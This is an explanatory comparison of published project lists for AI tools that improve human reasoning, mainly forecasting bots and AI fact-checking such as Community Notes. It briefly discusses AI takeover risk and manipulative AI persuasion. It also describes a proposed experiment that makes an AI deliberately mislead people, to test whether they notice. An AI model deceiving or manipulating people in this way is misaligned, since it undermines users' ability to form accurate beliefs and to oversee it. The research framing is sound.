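# Project Lists for AI Tools That Improve Reasoning Before Transformative AI: A Comparison

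## The lists, their authors and their purpose

A small group of researchers uses the term "AI for epistemics" to mean using AI to help people and institutions form accurate beliefs. Epistemics, a word borrowed from philosophy, covers how people form beliefs and how often they turn out to be right. Benjamin Todd, in *The most interesting startup idea I've seen recently* (2024), describes it more simply as the ability to know what is true. Since about 2021, members of this group have published lists of projects for others to take up. An entry might be a program that estimates the probability of a future event, a browser extension that supplies the context a news article leaves out, or a public scoreboard of which chatbots flatter their users.

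Most of the authors are longtermists, who hold that protecting the long-run future is among the most important moral aims, or researchers in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep advanced AI from doing serious harm. They write with transformative AI in mind, meaning AI that could do most economically valuable work or otherwise change society as much as the industrial revolution did. Lukas Finnveden, who wrote two of the lists, uses a more demanding description in *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of advanced AI. He describes AI that could automate almost every economically relevant task humans can do.

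### Why the authors want better tools for reasoning

The argument starts with the speed of technological progress. Todd imagines a century of it arriving in under five years. In that period somebody will have to judge how likely a new system is to be misaligned, or to pursue goals its makers did not intend, and how releasing it would affect the economy. Andreas Stuhlmüller of Elicit, which builds AI research tools, put the worry less dramatically in a speech that appears in Manifund's *AI for Epistemics Hackathon*, an account of a one-day event in 2025. He expects people and organisations to make mistakes for the fairly uninteresting reason that they did not have time to think things through.

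Finnveden thinks knowing more would help because very few people want AI to seize power or humanity to die out. If he is right, most of the danger comes from "unforced errors", in which powerful people underestimate a risk they would have avoided had they seen it clearly. In the August 2024 essay, he wrote that his probability of an AI takeover would more than halve if he expected people to have reasonable, well-calibrated beliefs about the risk. That is one person's judgement, and a sceptic could reject the diagnosis behind it. A company that fully understands the danger may still press ahead because it expects a rival to do the same, and a better forecast would not change its incentives. Finnveden grants part of this objection. He thinks political and self-serving motives already keep society's beliefs worse than its technology allows, and he does not expect those motives to fade on their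 own.

In his first list, Forethought's *Project ideas* (2024), Finnveden describes how AI could either improve or worsen people's judgement. On the hopeful side, he thinks people could one day have more confidence in an AI system's honesty than they can have in a human expert's, though in some cases only after real progress on alignment. People can already agree on an answer when the evidence is overwhelming, and cheap AI labour could help society settle much harder questions by gathering equally strong evidence on them.

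His remaining reason is that when testing an AI system, an experimenter can control what it has seen, which is nearly impossible with a person. The experimenter could train a system only on material from before a certain date, ask it what happened next, compare several methods of reasoning, and keep the one that did best. Good results on unseen questions would also be evidence that the system is reporting honestly and that its long investigations are productive. The method needs answers to check against, and much of ethics and philosophy has none. Finnveden hopes that habits of reasoning that work on checkable questions will also work on the rest, but this has not yet been shown.

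Finnveden lists several dangers. AI systems could become far better than humans at persuasion, partly because they would have more practice at conversation than any person has ever had, and people's beliefs might then follow the wishes of whoever controls the systems. Personal assistants that filter information could protect users from manipulation, but users might also ask them to block any argument for a view they currently find repugnant. If that view were correct, those users might never find out. Communities could press their members to filter in the same way. A slower danger is that if AI systems make all the decisions that matter, people could keep their power however poor their own judgement becomes. Until now, groups with badly mistaken beliefs have tended to lose influence. Finnveden says he does not know how much this pressure has mattered in the past, but he cannot rule it out.

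Some support for the general worry has since come from inside the industry. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), most of them at Google DeepMind, write in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* that language models already curate the information people receive, often in place of a search engine, and shape a society's shared knowledge. They are describing models in wide use today, so their point holds whether or not transformative AI comes soon.

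Finnveden argues against waiting for AI that is good enough at analysis to solve these problems, because nobody knows whether AI's ability to analyse a danger will arrive before or after the ability that creates it. Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt argue similarly in Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) that when capabilities are moving quickly, bringing a protective tool forward by even a few months could make it arrive before the dangerous capability instead of after.

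Finnveden also argues for path dependence, the idea that early choices are hard to undo. Reputations for reliability take years to build, so an institution that people will need to trust in a crisis should start building its record now. Nobody yet knows which side of many political disputes AI-based methods will favour. People who would accept such a method today, expecting it to support their views, may refuse once it contradicts them. Finnveden calls this period of uncertainty a "veil of ignorance", a term from philosophy. He considers the argument for path dependence less solid than the argument that AI's influence on belief matters, which he calls very solid.

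### The seven main lists

In this comparison, a project list is a published document by longtermist or AI safety researchers, or their funders, that names several specific things someone could build, study or advocate in this area. This definition excludes general essays on why truth matters and papers that describe a single tool. The documents that qualify are of very different kinds.

Todd's list is a blog post and Finnveden's two are long essays. *Hackathon categories* (Cotton-Barratt, Douglas and Goldhaber, 2025) describes eight ideas for the event at which Stuhlmüller spoke, several with step-by-step instructions for a prototype. About 40 people took part and the judges saw nine projects, but the organisers at Manifund afterwards doubted that participants had made much use of the document. The Future of Life Foundation, which helps new organisations get started, published its ideas with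 a recruitment notice, *Fellowship on AI for Human Reasoning*. The fellowship offered twelve weeks of support from July to October 2025 and a stipend of $25,000 to $50,000, and the suggested projects were on a companion site. The most elaborate list is Forethought's *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026), which describes 19 technologies nobody has yet built in full, with hand-drawn pictures of how some of them might look. It appeared as a series but is treated here as one list.

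| List | Author | Date | Intended reader | Form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought, *Project ideas* | Lukas Finnveden | January 2024 | People looking for a project, with labels for the skills each one needs | Long essay, part of a series |
| Todd | Benjamin Todd | May 2024 | Would-be founders of companies and non-profits | Short blog post |
| Forethought, *What's Important* | Lukas Finnveden | August 2024 | Mainly technical researchers, including those inside AI companies | Essay with criteria for choosing projects |
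| Forethought, *AI Tools* | Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt | March 2025 | People who work on existential risk | Strategy paper with tables of applications |
| *Hackathon categories* | Owen Cotton-Barratt, Raymond Douglas and Ben Goldhaber | 2025 | Hackathon participants | Working document |
| Future of Life Foundation | Future of Life Foundation | May 2025 | Researchers and builders applying for a place | Fellowship call |
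| Forethought, *Design sketches* | Forethought | December 2025 to February 2026 | Builders, and readers who want to picture the tools | Series of illustrated sketches |

Each list's contents depend a good deal on its intended readers. Todd writes for founders, so he looks for a product that can earn money before any crisis. He suggests starting with ordinary problems in a field such as finance, building scale and credibility there, and perhaps offering political leaders a free version so that they already know the tool when they face a hard decision about AI. A hackathon list has to favour projects that a small team can demonstrate in eight hours.

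Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt give career advice to the whole existential risk field. They think perhaps 30 per cent of the people working in it should already be focusing on useful AI applications. These include automated alignment research, information security and pandemic monitoring as well as epistemic tools.

For the same reason, an idea's absence from a list is weak evidence that the list's author dislikes it. Finnveden's August essay has far more on technical projects than on the institutions and habits that would let people trust AI-produced findings appropriately. He attributes this to how the essay came to be written and says he does not think work on institutions and habits matters less.

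### Forerunners and shorter lists

These lists have two forerunners. *Truthful AI* (Evans et al., 2021) argued for standards of truthfulness that AI systems would have to meet and for institutions to check whether they do. Finnveden's first list refers readers to it for details on certification. The other forerunner was broader. In early 2022 the FTX Future Fund (2022), a longtermist grantmaker that collapsed with the FTX cryptocurrency exchange later that year, offered $5,000 for each new project idea it liked enough to add to its own longlist. Entrants filed some of their ideas under "Epistemic Institutions". One of these proposed improving collective judgement without AI, through an expert panel on the failures of the Covid-19 response.

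Coefficient Giving, the grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy, published the fullest of the other documents that meet the rule. Its *Request for Proposals* asked for work on "AI for forecasting" and "AI for sound reasoning" and gave many examples of each. Benjamin Tereick and Javier Prieto were its main authors, with substantial input from Finnveden. They planned to give out about $8 million to $10 million, typically in grants of $100,000 to $1 million, and wrote that they were much less certain about sound reasoning than about forecasting.

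The Foresight Institute, a non-profit that funds work on emerging technology, made automating research and forecasting one of the four areas of its AI safety programme, which was worth about $5 million a year. The examples in its *Request for Proposals* include debates between AI agents to improve forecasts and automatic scoring of whether scientific findings would replicate.

Individuals have published shorter lists. Ozzie Gooen, who runs the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute, has outlined ideas ranging from AI auditors for organisations to tests of whether a forecasting system contradicts itself. A post on the forum LessWrong, *potentially useful projects*, collects ideas for people who want to use "Wise AI" to steer the world towards good outcomes. Its author warns that a few of the ideas might do more harm than good.

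New lists have continued to appear in 2026. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* was out by April. Its authors expect AI to do much of the work of building such tools soon, so they mostly recommend preparing for that by collecting data that will take human time to gather, persuading well-funded organisations to care, and making the tools open to audit. They expect that getting people to trust the right tools will eventually be the hard part.

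Funding for the tools has been less steady than the ideas for them. Coefficient Giving stopped taking applications on 7 February 2026 and announced later that month that it was winding down its Forecasting Fund and would make fewer grants from the call than planned. Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes*, a call with a deadline of 31 October 2026, has headings for local computing, coordination and accountability, and AI-driven science, but no longer has one for forecasting. Coefficient Giving gave no reason in its notice, and Foresight explains only that it chose areas it considers neglected and believes it is well placed to fund, so neither change should be read as a judgement on the tools.

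### What the lists propose

The lists from 2025 onwards widen the subject to include coordination. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt cover tools for negotiating agreements and verifying treaties as well as epistemic tools, the Future of Life Foundation recruited for "coordination and epistemics" together, and six of Forethought's 19 sketches concern bargaining, arbitration, private verification and similar tasks. This partly answers the objection that rivals can see a danger clearly and still race towards it, since such rivals need a deal they can trust more than they need another forecast. But Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt warn that a small clique could use some tools for making deals to take and hold power. This comparison does not cover deal-making tools.

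The epistemic proposals fall into four groups, which overlap slightly. The first is forecasting bots and AI analysts, which estimate what is likely to happen and work out what it would mean. The second is AI fact-checking of what people read, including tools that trace a claim to its source or track how often a speaker has been right. The third is tools that help people argue and decide, for instance by finding where two people really disagree. The fourth is methods for making AI systems truthful and for letting outsiders check that they are.

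## The case for forecasting bots and AI analysts

Most forecasting bots in 2026 are programs that take a general model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, through a long research process. They produce probabilities without a human forecaster.

In July 2026, for *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, the blogger Scott Alexander asked a bot from the company FutureSearch how likely it was that the rate of colds would halve by 2040. Some philanthropists had just started a project to end respiratory infections like the common cold. After five minutes and $8 in fees, the bot returned 7 per cent, with 212 sources. A bot from a rival company, Preseen, gave 8.8 per cent, and a human superforecaster (someone with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts) gave 5 to 10 per cent. The agreement is encouraging, but nobody can check the answer before 2040.

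### Why the authors want forecasts

If Finnveden is right about unforced errors, a trusted forecast could prevent some of them. His January 2024 list for Forethought says forecasts would help even more if they were conditional, meaning that they gave the probability of an outcome given a particular action. For example, a government deciding whether to allow the release of an AI system needs to know the risk under each option.

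Forethought's *Design sketches* (2026) argues that society as a whole benefits when many people can get the same analysis, because it becomes harder for anyone to profit from knowing more than everyone else or to push a misleading story. Forethought also hopes for early warning of slow changes, such as people gradually losing influence to AI systems, which are hard to stop if nobody notices them.

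The other argument is about training. Finnveden would like AI to improve faster at understanding the world than at building new technology, because new technology brings accidents and misuse. But building usually gives better feedback, since engineers can soon tell whether a machine works. In work like policy analysis, the analyst may never learn whether the advice was right. Forecasting is an exception, because developers can score a forecast about next month when the month ends.

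### How to score a forecast

The usual measure of forecasting accuracy is the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome across all questions. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A lower score is better.

Suppose a bot puts the chance of a ceasefire at 80 per cent, an interest-rate cut at 30 per cent and a minister's resignation at 10 per cent, and only the ceasefire happens. The squared errors are 0.04, 0.09 and 0.01, so the Brier score, their average, is about 0.047. Answering 50 per cent every time would give a score of 0.25.

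If an event's real probability is *p* and the forecaster says *q*, the expected Brier score is *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)². The first term comes from chance, and no forecaster can remove it. The second is the penalty for getting the probability wrong, and it disappears only when *q* equals *p*. If an event is 70 per cent likely, a forecaster who says so can expect a score of 0.21, while one who exaggerates to 90 per cent can expect a worse score of 0.25. This makes the Brier score a sensible target for training, since a system cannot improve its average by overstating its confidence.

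### Writing questions automatically

Training forecasting bots takes far more questions than human tournament organisers can write. In his August 2024 essay for Forethought, Finnveden proposes that one AI system write questions about tomorrow's newspaper, another forecast the answers, and a third read the paper the next day and resolve the questions. The supply of questions would then grow with computing power instead of experts' time, so he expects the method to last. His main concern at the time was that models might not yet be good enough to make this easy.

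A simpler version of the idea was running within weeks. *ForecastBench* (2024), by Karger, Bastani and colleagues, introduced a regularly updated set of 1,000 automatically generated questions about events that had not yet happened when the forecasters answered. Some questions come from templates that a program fills in with public data on subjects such as armed conflict, the economy and share prices. The others come from websites where people forecast or bet on events.

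Automated grading works best for events that leave a clear record. A program can easily check a share price, but it would struggle to check whether a treaty had made an arms race less dangerous. The *Design sketches* suggest experimenting with "fuzzy" grading for such cases, and with simulated worlds where every question has an answer. Success in a simulated world would help only if it carried over to the real one, so they also propose testing whether it does.

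### Past-casting and later information

Waiting for future events to test a forecasting system is slow. Finnveden's idea, called past-casting, is to test the system on past events that are later than anything it has seen. The easiest way is to take a model whose training data stopped some months ago and ask it about the months since. Todd mentions going further by building a model with data only up to 2023, then training it to predict 2024.

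A good forecaster also needs to read the news, which makes past-casting difficult because a web page dated March may contain a sentence that an editor added in June. Finnveden reports that Halawi and colleagues, who built an early forecasting system, dealt with this by allowing only a small number of websites with reliable dates, so their system could not use most of the web. Finnveden suggests looking for a page in web archives, checking its metadata for dates, or asking an AI to guess when it was written, and then comparing these methods.

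Pages need not be dated perfectly. If a method mistakes an old page for a new one, the forecaster only loses some evidence. Mistaking a new page for an old one can spoil the test by revealing the outcome, though a page that is very hard to recognise as new probably reveals little.

Small leaks still matter when the results are close. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review from Metaculus, a forecasting website, discusses a system that scored 0.108 on past ForecastBench questions, against 0.111 for the median superforecaster (lower is better). Its developers found leaks in 1.65 per cent of search results. If leaked answers cut the squared error from 0.36 to zero on just one question in a hundred, the average would fall by 0.0036, more than the system's 0.003 lead. The developers also tried the system on 64 live markets in August 2025, but acknowledged that this was too few to distinguish its performance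 from the market consensus.

Finnveden's most ambitious proposal is to sort a model's entire training data by date and train on it in that order. The model would constantly practice predicting text written later than anything it had trained on, and developers could insert explicit forecasting questions during training. Researchers could also save copies at different points to get a set of models whose training data ends in different years.

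Developers can't sort training data by date at short notice, because they have to choose the order before an expensive training run begins. Finnveden therefore wants small trials first. Developers normally mix old and new data, and he does not know whether sorting would weaken a model or strengthen it by making memorisation less useful. If the data is repeated, the developer would also have to choose between finishing with the old material first and spreading the repetitions out. To hide the past hundred years or more, researchers would need large amounts of artificial text, and the models that wrote it would have been trained on recent data and could include information about the present.

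### Short, medium and long horizons

Finnveden expects forecasting systems to learn differently depending on how far ahead they look. For tomorrow's news, AI can generate so many questions that a model can learn rules of thumb nobody could put into words. For events one to twelve months away, there will be too few resolved questions for that. Researchers can still instruct different systems to reason in different ways, check that they do, and see which ways give better forecasts. They can then teach those ways of reasoning to other models.

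Finnveden assumes there will be no answers to train on for questions that look more than a year ahead, so people will have to judge the reasoning themselves. He would use medium-range questions to learn how to do that. For example, if arguments from analogy turn out to mislead in six-month forecasts, people reviewing a ten-year forecast should be wary of them. Reviewers have to understand a lesson to apply it to a new case, so a 100,000-word prompt that works for unknown reasons wouldn't help them.

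The laboratory would also test whether people can detect a deceptive AI. One group of experiments would aim for the best possible forecasts. In another, a team would make the AI as subtly misleading as possible, and researchers would see whether the people taking its advice noticed. If they did not, Finnveden thinks everyone should assume that an AI with hidden aims could also mislead them about long-range questions. These experiments with people are more urgent than the purely automated ones, because researchers can withhold data about the past few years from a model, but people already remember those years.

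### From a vague question to an answer

Few people with a decision to make think in precisely worded forecasting questions, so Forethought's idea of "ambient superforecasting" starts from what they would type. In Forethought's example, a user asks how good UK AI will be in two years. The tool first finds several precise questions that capture parts of this, perhaps with the user's help. A specialised system then looks for comparable past cases, searches for other evidence and estimates a probability for each question. Finally, the tool turns the results into an answer and explains how the precise questions may differ from what the user meant.

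That last explanation matters because a bot could forecast the number of British AI companies very accurately and still give the user almost no information about how good their products will be. The authors therefore suggest building a tool that looks only for ways a precise question might miss the point of the original.

The Future of Life Foundation's fellowship call instead proposed that AI assist human forecasters, with the reasoning kept open to inspection. Finnveden wants automated forecasts too, but he gives a reason to care about inspection. An AI trained to predict the stock market might develop excellent ideas about the economy, while its developers would see only the prices it predicted. Keeping a person in charge of each forecast is slower and more expensive than leaving it to a bot. That seems worthwhile for a ten-year forecast with no track record behind it, but probably not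 for a hundred routine questions a day.

In *Hackathon categories*, Ben Goldhaber proposes that people supply information and AI make the forecast. Each contributor gets a score for how valuable their information was, and further credit after the event if it pointed towards the actual outcome. The entry does not specify a formula, but the Brier score could provide one. Suppose a bot gives a factory a 30 per cent chance of opening on time, and an engineer's report raises this to 60 per cent. If the factory opens on time, the squared error falls from 0.49 to 0.16, and the engineer earns 0.33. If it opens late, the error rises from 0.09 to 0.36, and the engineer loses 0.27. Such a system could reward people who know one useful fact but are not good at estimating probabilities.

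### Scenarios and public intelligence

A single probability is often not enough to act on. Robert de Neufville argues in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that decision-makers also need to know why something is likely and what would change that. He is a forecaster who works with Preseen, so he has an interest in the technology, but his point applies equally to human forecasts.

In Forethought's sketch of automated scenario planning, a user describes a situation and a possible action. The system identifies the main actors and simulates what happens over time. AI models make each actor's decisions, as in a role-playing game, and another AI, the "game master", judges the results. After hundreds of runs, the system reports how often each outcome occurred and where a small change made a large difference. The user can then try a different action.

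Readers could easily mistake these percentages for forecasts. If the game master consistently overrates military force, for example, every run will contain that error, so running the game more often will not remove it. The authors acknowledge this, and also that nobody can check a scenario about 2030 until 2030. They propose running the system on historical situations and comparing its near-term results with expert forecasts. Until somebody does this, it is safer to use the game for its traditional purpose of making planners consider possibilities they had missed.

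Forethought's third sketch covers the present, using open-source intelligence, which is the analysis of public information such as company accounts, official statements and news reports. A reader could select any reported action and get a short account of the likely motives behind it. The system would keep a database of facts and earlier conclusions about organisations and people, compare each news story with it, and send the reader only the most important points. Forethought suggests starting in one field, such as geopolitics, with experts to advise on good practice.

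One of their examples is a tool for assessing conflicting accounts. After a cyberattack, a company might blame a foreign state while its competitors suspect an employee. The tool would put a probability on each explanation, show which evidence supports it, and let readers enter their own starting assumptions. A language model can easily produce plausible motives, though, and public evidence may never show which is right. The most important facts are often private, and organisations that expect such analysis will choose more carefully what to reveal. The authors still guess that the tool would do more good than harm, but say they are not confident.

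Finnveden imagines an organisation built around this kind of work. It would use the best available AI to investigate important questions and publish its reasoning in full, much as the charity evaluator GiveWell does for its recommendations. He is less interested in tools for narrow tasks, such as combining the results of medical trials, because even perfect automation there would do little for wider strategy.

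### How good the bots are in late 2026

In the first ForecastBench comparison, on 200 questions, expert forecasters clearly beat the best model. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark, reported in *How well can large language models predict the future?* (October 2025) that the best model had a Brier score of 0.101, against 0.081 for superforecasters. Models were improving by about 0.016 a year, and at that rate they would match superforecasters in late 2026.

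Parity with superforecasters came slightly earlier than expected. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026, reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent evidence and combines the forecasts of several models. The institute said the results were more consistent with parity than with an AI lead.

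The human forecasts in this comparison come from 39 superforecasters who answered once, in July 2024. The institute uses a statistical adjustment to compare them with systems that answered different questions two years later. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasting services, objects in *Not So Fast* that the superforecasters worked largely alone, although research shows teams do better. The company has an obvious commercial interest, but the institute itself says the comparison becomes less reliable with time, and it planned a new human round for autumn 2026.

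Another problem is that ForecastBench shows participants the current market price on questions taken from forecasting and betting sites. An earlier model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw. In *The Copier Line*, the pseudonymous analyst Dominus (2026) found that 442 of 527 entries did significantly worse than the price they were shown, and that none reliably beat it after correcting for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. On the 57 market questions that had resolved, the superforecasters scored 0.083 and the market 0.100.

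The institute's own test models did little better than somebody who always answers 50 per cent until they were given the market price. They then improved greatly, but would have done better still if they had just copied the price. The superforecasters saw the prices too, so the finding that Cassi's system is about level with them still holds. But the result is less informative about questions that have no market, which include many of those the lists' authors care about most.

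Metaculus runs a better-controlled contest between bots and ten professional forecasters. Both answer the same live questions, and the organisers hide the professionals' forecasts so that bots cannot copy them. Metaculus compares the professionals' combined forecast with the combined forecast of the ten bots that did best on a separate set of questions. The spring 2026 comparison used 99 questions, on subjects such as Tesla's deliveries and OpenAI's plans to sell shares. A negative score means the professionals did better, and zero means a tie.

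| Season | Bot team's score | Professionals ahead by more than chance could explain? |
|---|---|---|
| July to September 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| October to December 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| January to March 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| April to June 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The summer figures come from Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026). Four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot that season, down from nine in the spring. The best bots are much better than the rest. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, so a bot picked at random is unlikely to do as well as the leaders.

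De Neufville wrote in 2025 that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. He changed his mind in August 2026, when bots held five of the top ten places in another Metaculus tournament, including first. He used to think human judgement mattered more, but now suspects that people often rely on it because they lack time for a full analysis, which a bot can do in half an hour. For one question, Preseen's bot read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. He still finds that bots are sometimes too confident or make mistakes with probability.

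On questions that resolve within months, the best bots are roughly as accurate as the best people. They may not become much more accurate than that. Alexander quotes a prediction by the researchers Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events, because too much of the outcome is chance. Even if they are right, a forecast that costs $8 is useful in many places where a team of superforecasters, which costs thousands of dollars and takes several weeks, is not. Organisations may still not act on these forecasts.

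### Do short-range results carry over?

The decisions that motivate the lists involve unprecedented events, sometimes many years away. A good record of forecasting elections and share prices may be little evidence of skill at forecasting those events. Forethought acknowledges that past cases help least with some of the most important questions, and that current models often fail to detect when a question is unlike anything they have encountered.

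The scoring makes this worse because it barely penalizes errors about rare events. Suppose the real chance of a catastrophe is 5 per cent and a bot says 1 per cent. By the formula above, the mistake adds only 0.0016 to the bot's expected Brier score. The gap between the best model and the superforecasters in October 2025 was 0.020, more than twelve times as large. A bot could therefore match superforecasters on a benchmark while underestimating the chance of a rare disaster by a factor of five. Dominus also found that the price was already within five percentage points of 0 or 100 in half of ForecastBench's market questions, which means much of the test consists of nearly settled questions.

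Evidence from human forecasters is mixed. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and specialists to forecast risks from AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers the 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025 and finds the two groups about equally accurate. Sceptics can point out that proven forecasting skill gave no advantage over subject knowledge, while supporters can reply that generalists kept up with specialists in the specialists' own fields. The longer-range questions are still open, so neither side can say much about accuracy on them.

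Forecasters have been particularly bad at predicting AI progress. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated it every year. In summer 2026, they gave AI a 5 per cent chance of solving a Millennium Problem (one of seven famous mathematical problems with a million-dollar prize) that year, and it then solved one. Some of the experts Alexander consulted do not think there is a systematic problem. Still, this record should make the people who wrote the project lists cautious, because AI progress is the subject on which they most want good forecasts.

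There is also direct evidence that skill does not always carry over. Alexander reports that about a year earlier the institute had tested AI on conditional questions, the kind Finnveden considers most useful, and found that it did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Even a good conditional forecast may not show what causes what. If a recession is more likely in years when the opposition wins an election, the reason may be that a weak economy helped it win. The institute is now studying this problem with the strategy game *Freeciv*, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what follows.

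Finnveden proposes experimenting with medium-range questions and with models trained only on data from before a certain date. One strength of this reply is that it makes the objection testable. Researchers could take a model whose training data stops thirty years ago, ask it about the following decade, and see whether the methods that worked at six months still worked at ten years. But the experiment needs a capable model with no later information leaked into its training data, and history contains few events as disruptive as those predicted in the lists. Success at predicting an ordinary decade would therefore be reassuring but not conclusive.

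If progress becomes very fast, even a forecast for the next six months would help with large decisions, as supporters might point out. But a shorter horizon only partly solves the problem of old patterns becoming unreliable. Surprises cause that more than the passage of time does, and six months in which AI transforms research could contain more surprises than ten ordinary years.

Alexander faced this himself when he asked two bots about a treaty between the United States and China to slow AI, with technical checks on data centres. They gave it a 1 and a 2.2 per cent chance. He supports such a treaty, and he decided that the question was probably outside what the bots are good at. He may be right, but people can say the same of any forecast they dislike. Forethought suggests that a tool should warn users when a question falls in an area where its record is weak. If the warning came before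 the answer, users would find it harder to apply it only to unwelcome forecasts.

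## The case for AI fact-checking of what people read

Several of the lists propose that AI should check articles and posts as people read them. People who consult a forecast already have a question in mind, but much of what they believe comes from things they read without one.

Forethought's *Design sketches* describes four tools for checking what people read. "Community notes for everything" would add context to misleading passages anywhere on the web. Rhetoric highlighting would mark sentences that are misleadingly persuasive or misstate their sources. Reliability tracking would score a public speaker's past claims, predictions and promises by topic. Provenance tracing would follow a claim back through its citations to the original evidence. AI would do the checking in all four, so they depend on AI systems being truthful.

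### Making honesty the best policy

Forethought expects AI fact-checking to help mostly by changing what people say, and less by making readers better informed. When most public statements are honest, a lie stands out, someone thinks it worth investigating, and the liar's reputation suffers. When lying is common, another lie is unsurprising and does the liar little harm, so people keep lying. Forethought compares this to corruption, which can also settle at a high or low level and stay there.

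New technology can move a society from one level to the other by making honesty easier or harder to monitor. If AI makes it easy to expose misleading statements reliably, people who expect exposure will make fewer of them. Readers would then benefit even if they never opened a fact-check. Forethought thinks that gaining power by manipulating opinion would also become harder, and that society would more easily notice which actions risk a catastrophe.

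An invented example shows when fact-checking would make honesty the better strategy for a politician. Suppose a misleading claim gains the politician 10 points of support, and being exposed loses 50. If the public finds out about one such claim in ten, the expected loss is 5 points, so the politician still benefits from misleading people. At three in ten, the expected loss is 15 points, and honesty is the better strategy. But if the tool also wrongly accuses honest speakers 15 per cent of the time, an honest politician expects to lose 7.5 points. Lying then adds an expected loss of only 7.5 points, which is less than the 10 points it gains, so lying is again the better strategy. In general, honesty is better only when (*d* − *f*) × *c* is greater than *g*, where *d* is the detection rate, *f* the rate of false accusations, *c* the support lost through exposure and *g* the support gained by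 misleading people. A tool that catches more lies may therefore achieve nothing if it also makes more false accusations.

The damage from exposure is the hardest part to influence, because it depends on whether the audience cares. A politician whose supporters treat every correction as an attack loses little when corrected.

The best evidence on how fact-checking affects speakers comes from Community Notes, a system on the social network X that lets readers add context to posts. In *The Making of Community Notes*, a 2024 interview, Baxter, Coleman and colleagues, who built the system, recall that the White House retracted a post and corrected its statement after a note appeared. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by Chuai and colleagues that notes raise the odds of an author deleting a misleading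 post by 103 per cent. If authors would otherwise delete 5 per cent of such posts, notes would raise that to just under 10 per cent.

However, deleting a post is only a response to being exposed. Forethought's argument depends on authors writing fewer misleading posts afterwards, which a count of deletions doesn't measure.

### From one line to a design

In a single line of Forethought's *Project ideas* in January 2024, Finnveden wrote that AI could constantly fact-check everything and supply relevant statistics, or rough estimates where no statistics exist. He was describing an aid to one person's thinking. It might make its user much better informed, but it would have little effect on a speaker's reputation if nobody else saw what it found.

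*Hackathon categories* turned this idea into two possible prototypes. One would find context for any sentence on any website and choose what to show, either by imitating successful Community Notes or by having simulated raters with different biases vote on the options. The other would list the factual claims in an essay and check them against sources. It added that the results could help readers judge a source's integrity, an early hint of reliability tracking.

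The Future of Life Foundation's fellowship call was less specific, asking for tools to help people make sense of complex situations and leaving the designs to the fellows. The foundation has contributed more directly by helping to fund the bot that wrote the first AI note to appear on X. Of these four documents, only the *Design sketches* make the argument about speakers' incentives, and only they treat reliability tracking and provenance tracing as separate tools.

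### The agreement rule

Volunteers write Community Notes, and other volunteers rate them as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X shows a note to everyone only when people who have usually disagreed in their past ratings agree that it is helpful. In simplified form, its algorithm treats each rating as a sum:

rating = overall average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's slant)

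The program estimates these quantities from the ratings alone, with no data on anyone's politics. In practice, the viewpoint number corresponds closely to left and right.

Suppose 80 of 100 raters lean right and 20 lean left. One note is rated helpful by 90 per cent of the right and 10 per cent of the left, which gives it 74 votes. Another is rated helpful by 70 per cent of each side, which gives it 70 votes. A simple vote would favour the first note. The agreement rule attributes most of the first note's support to raters' political leanings. It estimates that a rater in the middle would have a 50 per cent chance of finding that note helpful, compared with 70 per cent for the second. This makes it hard for one political camp to capture the system.

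*Beyond Community Notes* (Lloyd, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 56 studies and reports that about 90 per cent of proposed notes never appear, because they get too few ratings or too little agreement. Under the rule, an accurate note stays hidden if one side rejects it. Coleman defends this on the grounds that a note people consider unfair will not inform them and may damage trust in the whole system. That makes the rule reasonable for informing readers but less good for changing speakers' behaviour, since a speaker whose followers reject every correction escapes exposure on the subjects where they may gain most from misleading people. Baxter points out that even bitter opponents often agree on concrete corrections, such as that a video of a bombing is two years old.

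Forethought would speed up the process by having AI predict which notes a broad range of readers will find helpful, given who is likely to visit the page. AI would write the note and link it to a longer report, and the browser would show it beside the text. Readers' reactions would later confirm or correct the prediction. When Cotton-Barratt, Lizka and Sourbut (2026) posted the sketches on a forum, one reader objected that browser extensions almost never spread widely.

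### What happened when AI began writing notes

X has adopted only part of this design. Since September 2025 it has let outside developers run AI systems that write notes, but only people can rate the notes. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) had proposed this division of labour.

nathanpmyoung, who developed the bot that the Future of Life Foundation helped to fund, describes its basic steps in *World's First AI Community Note*. One model searches the web and another drafts a note from the results. The bot then opens the cited page to check that it supports the note, and rejects notes on sarcastic posts or trivial errors. The draft must also say what did happen, because the bot tended to declare that something had not happened after seeing only a few search results. If a post spreads rumours that a president has died, for example, the note should give only the date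 of a recent public appearance.

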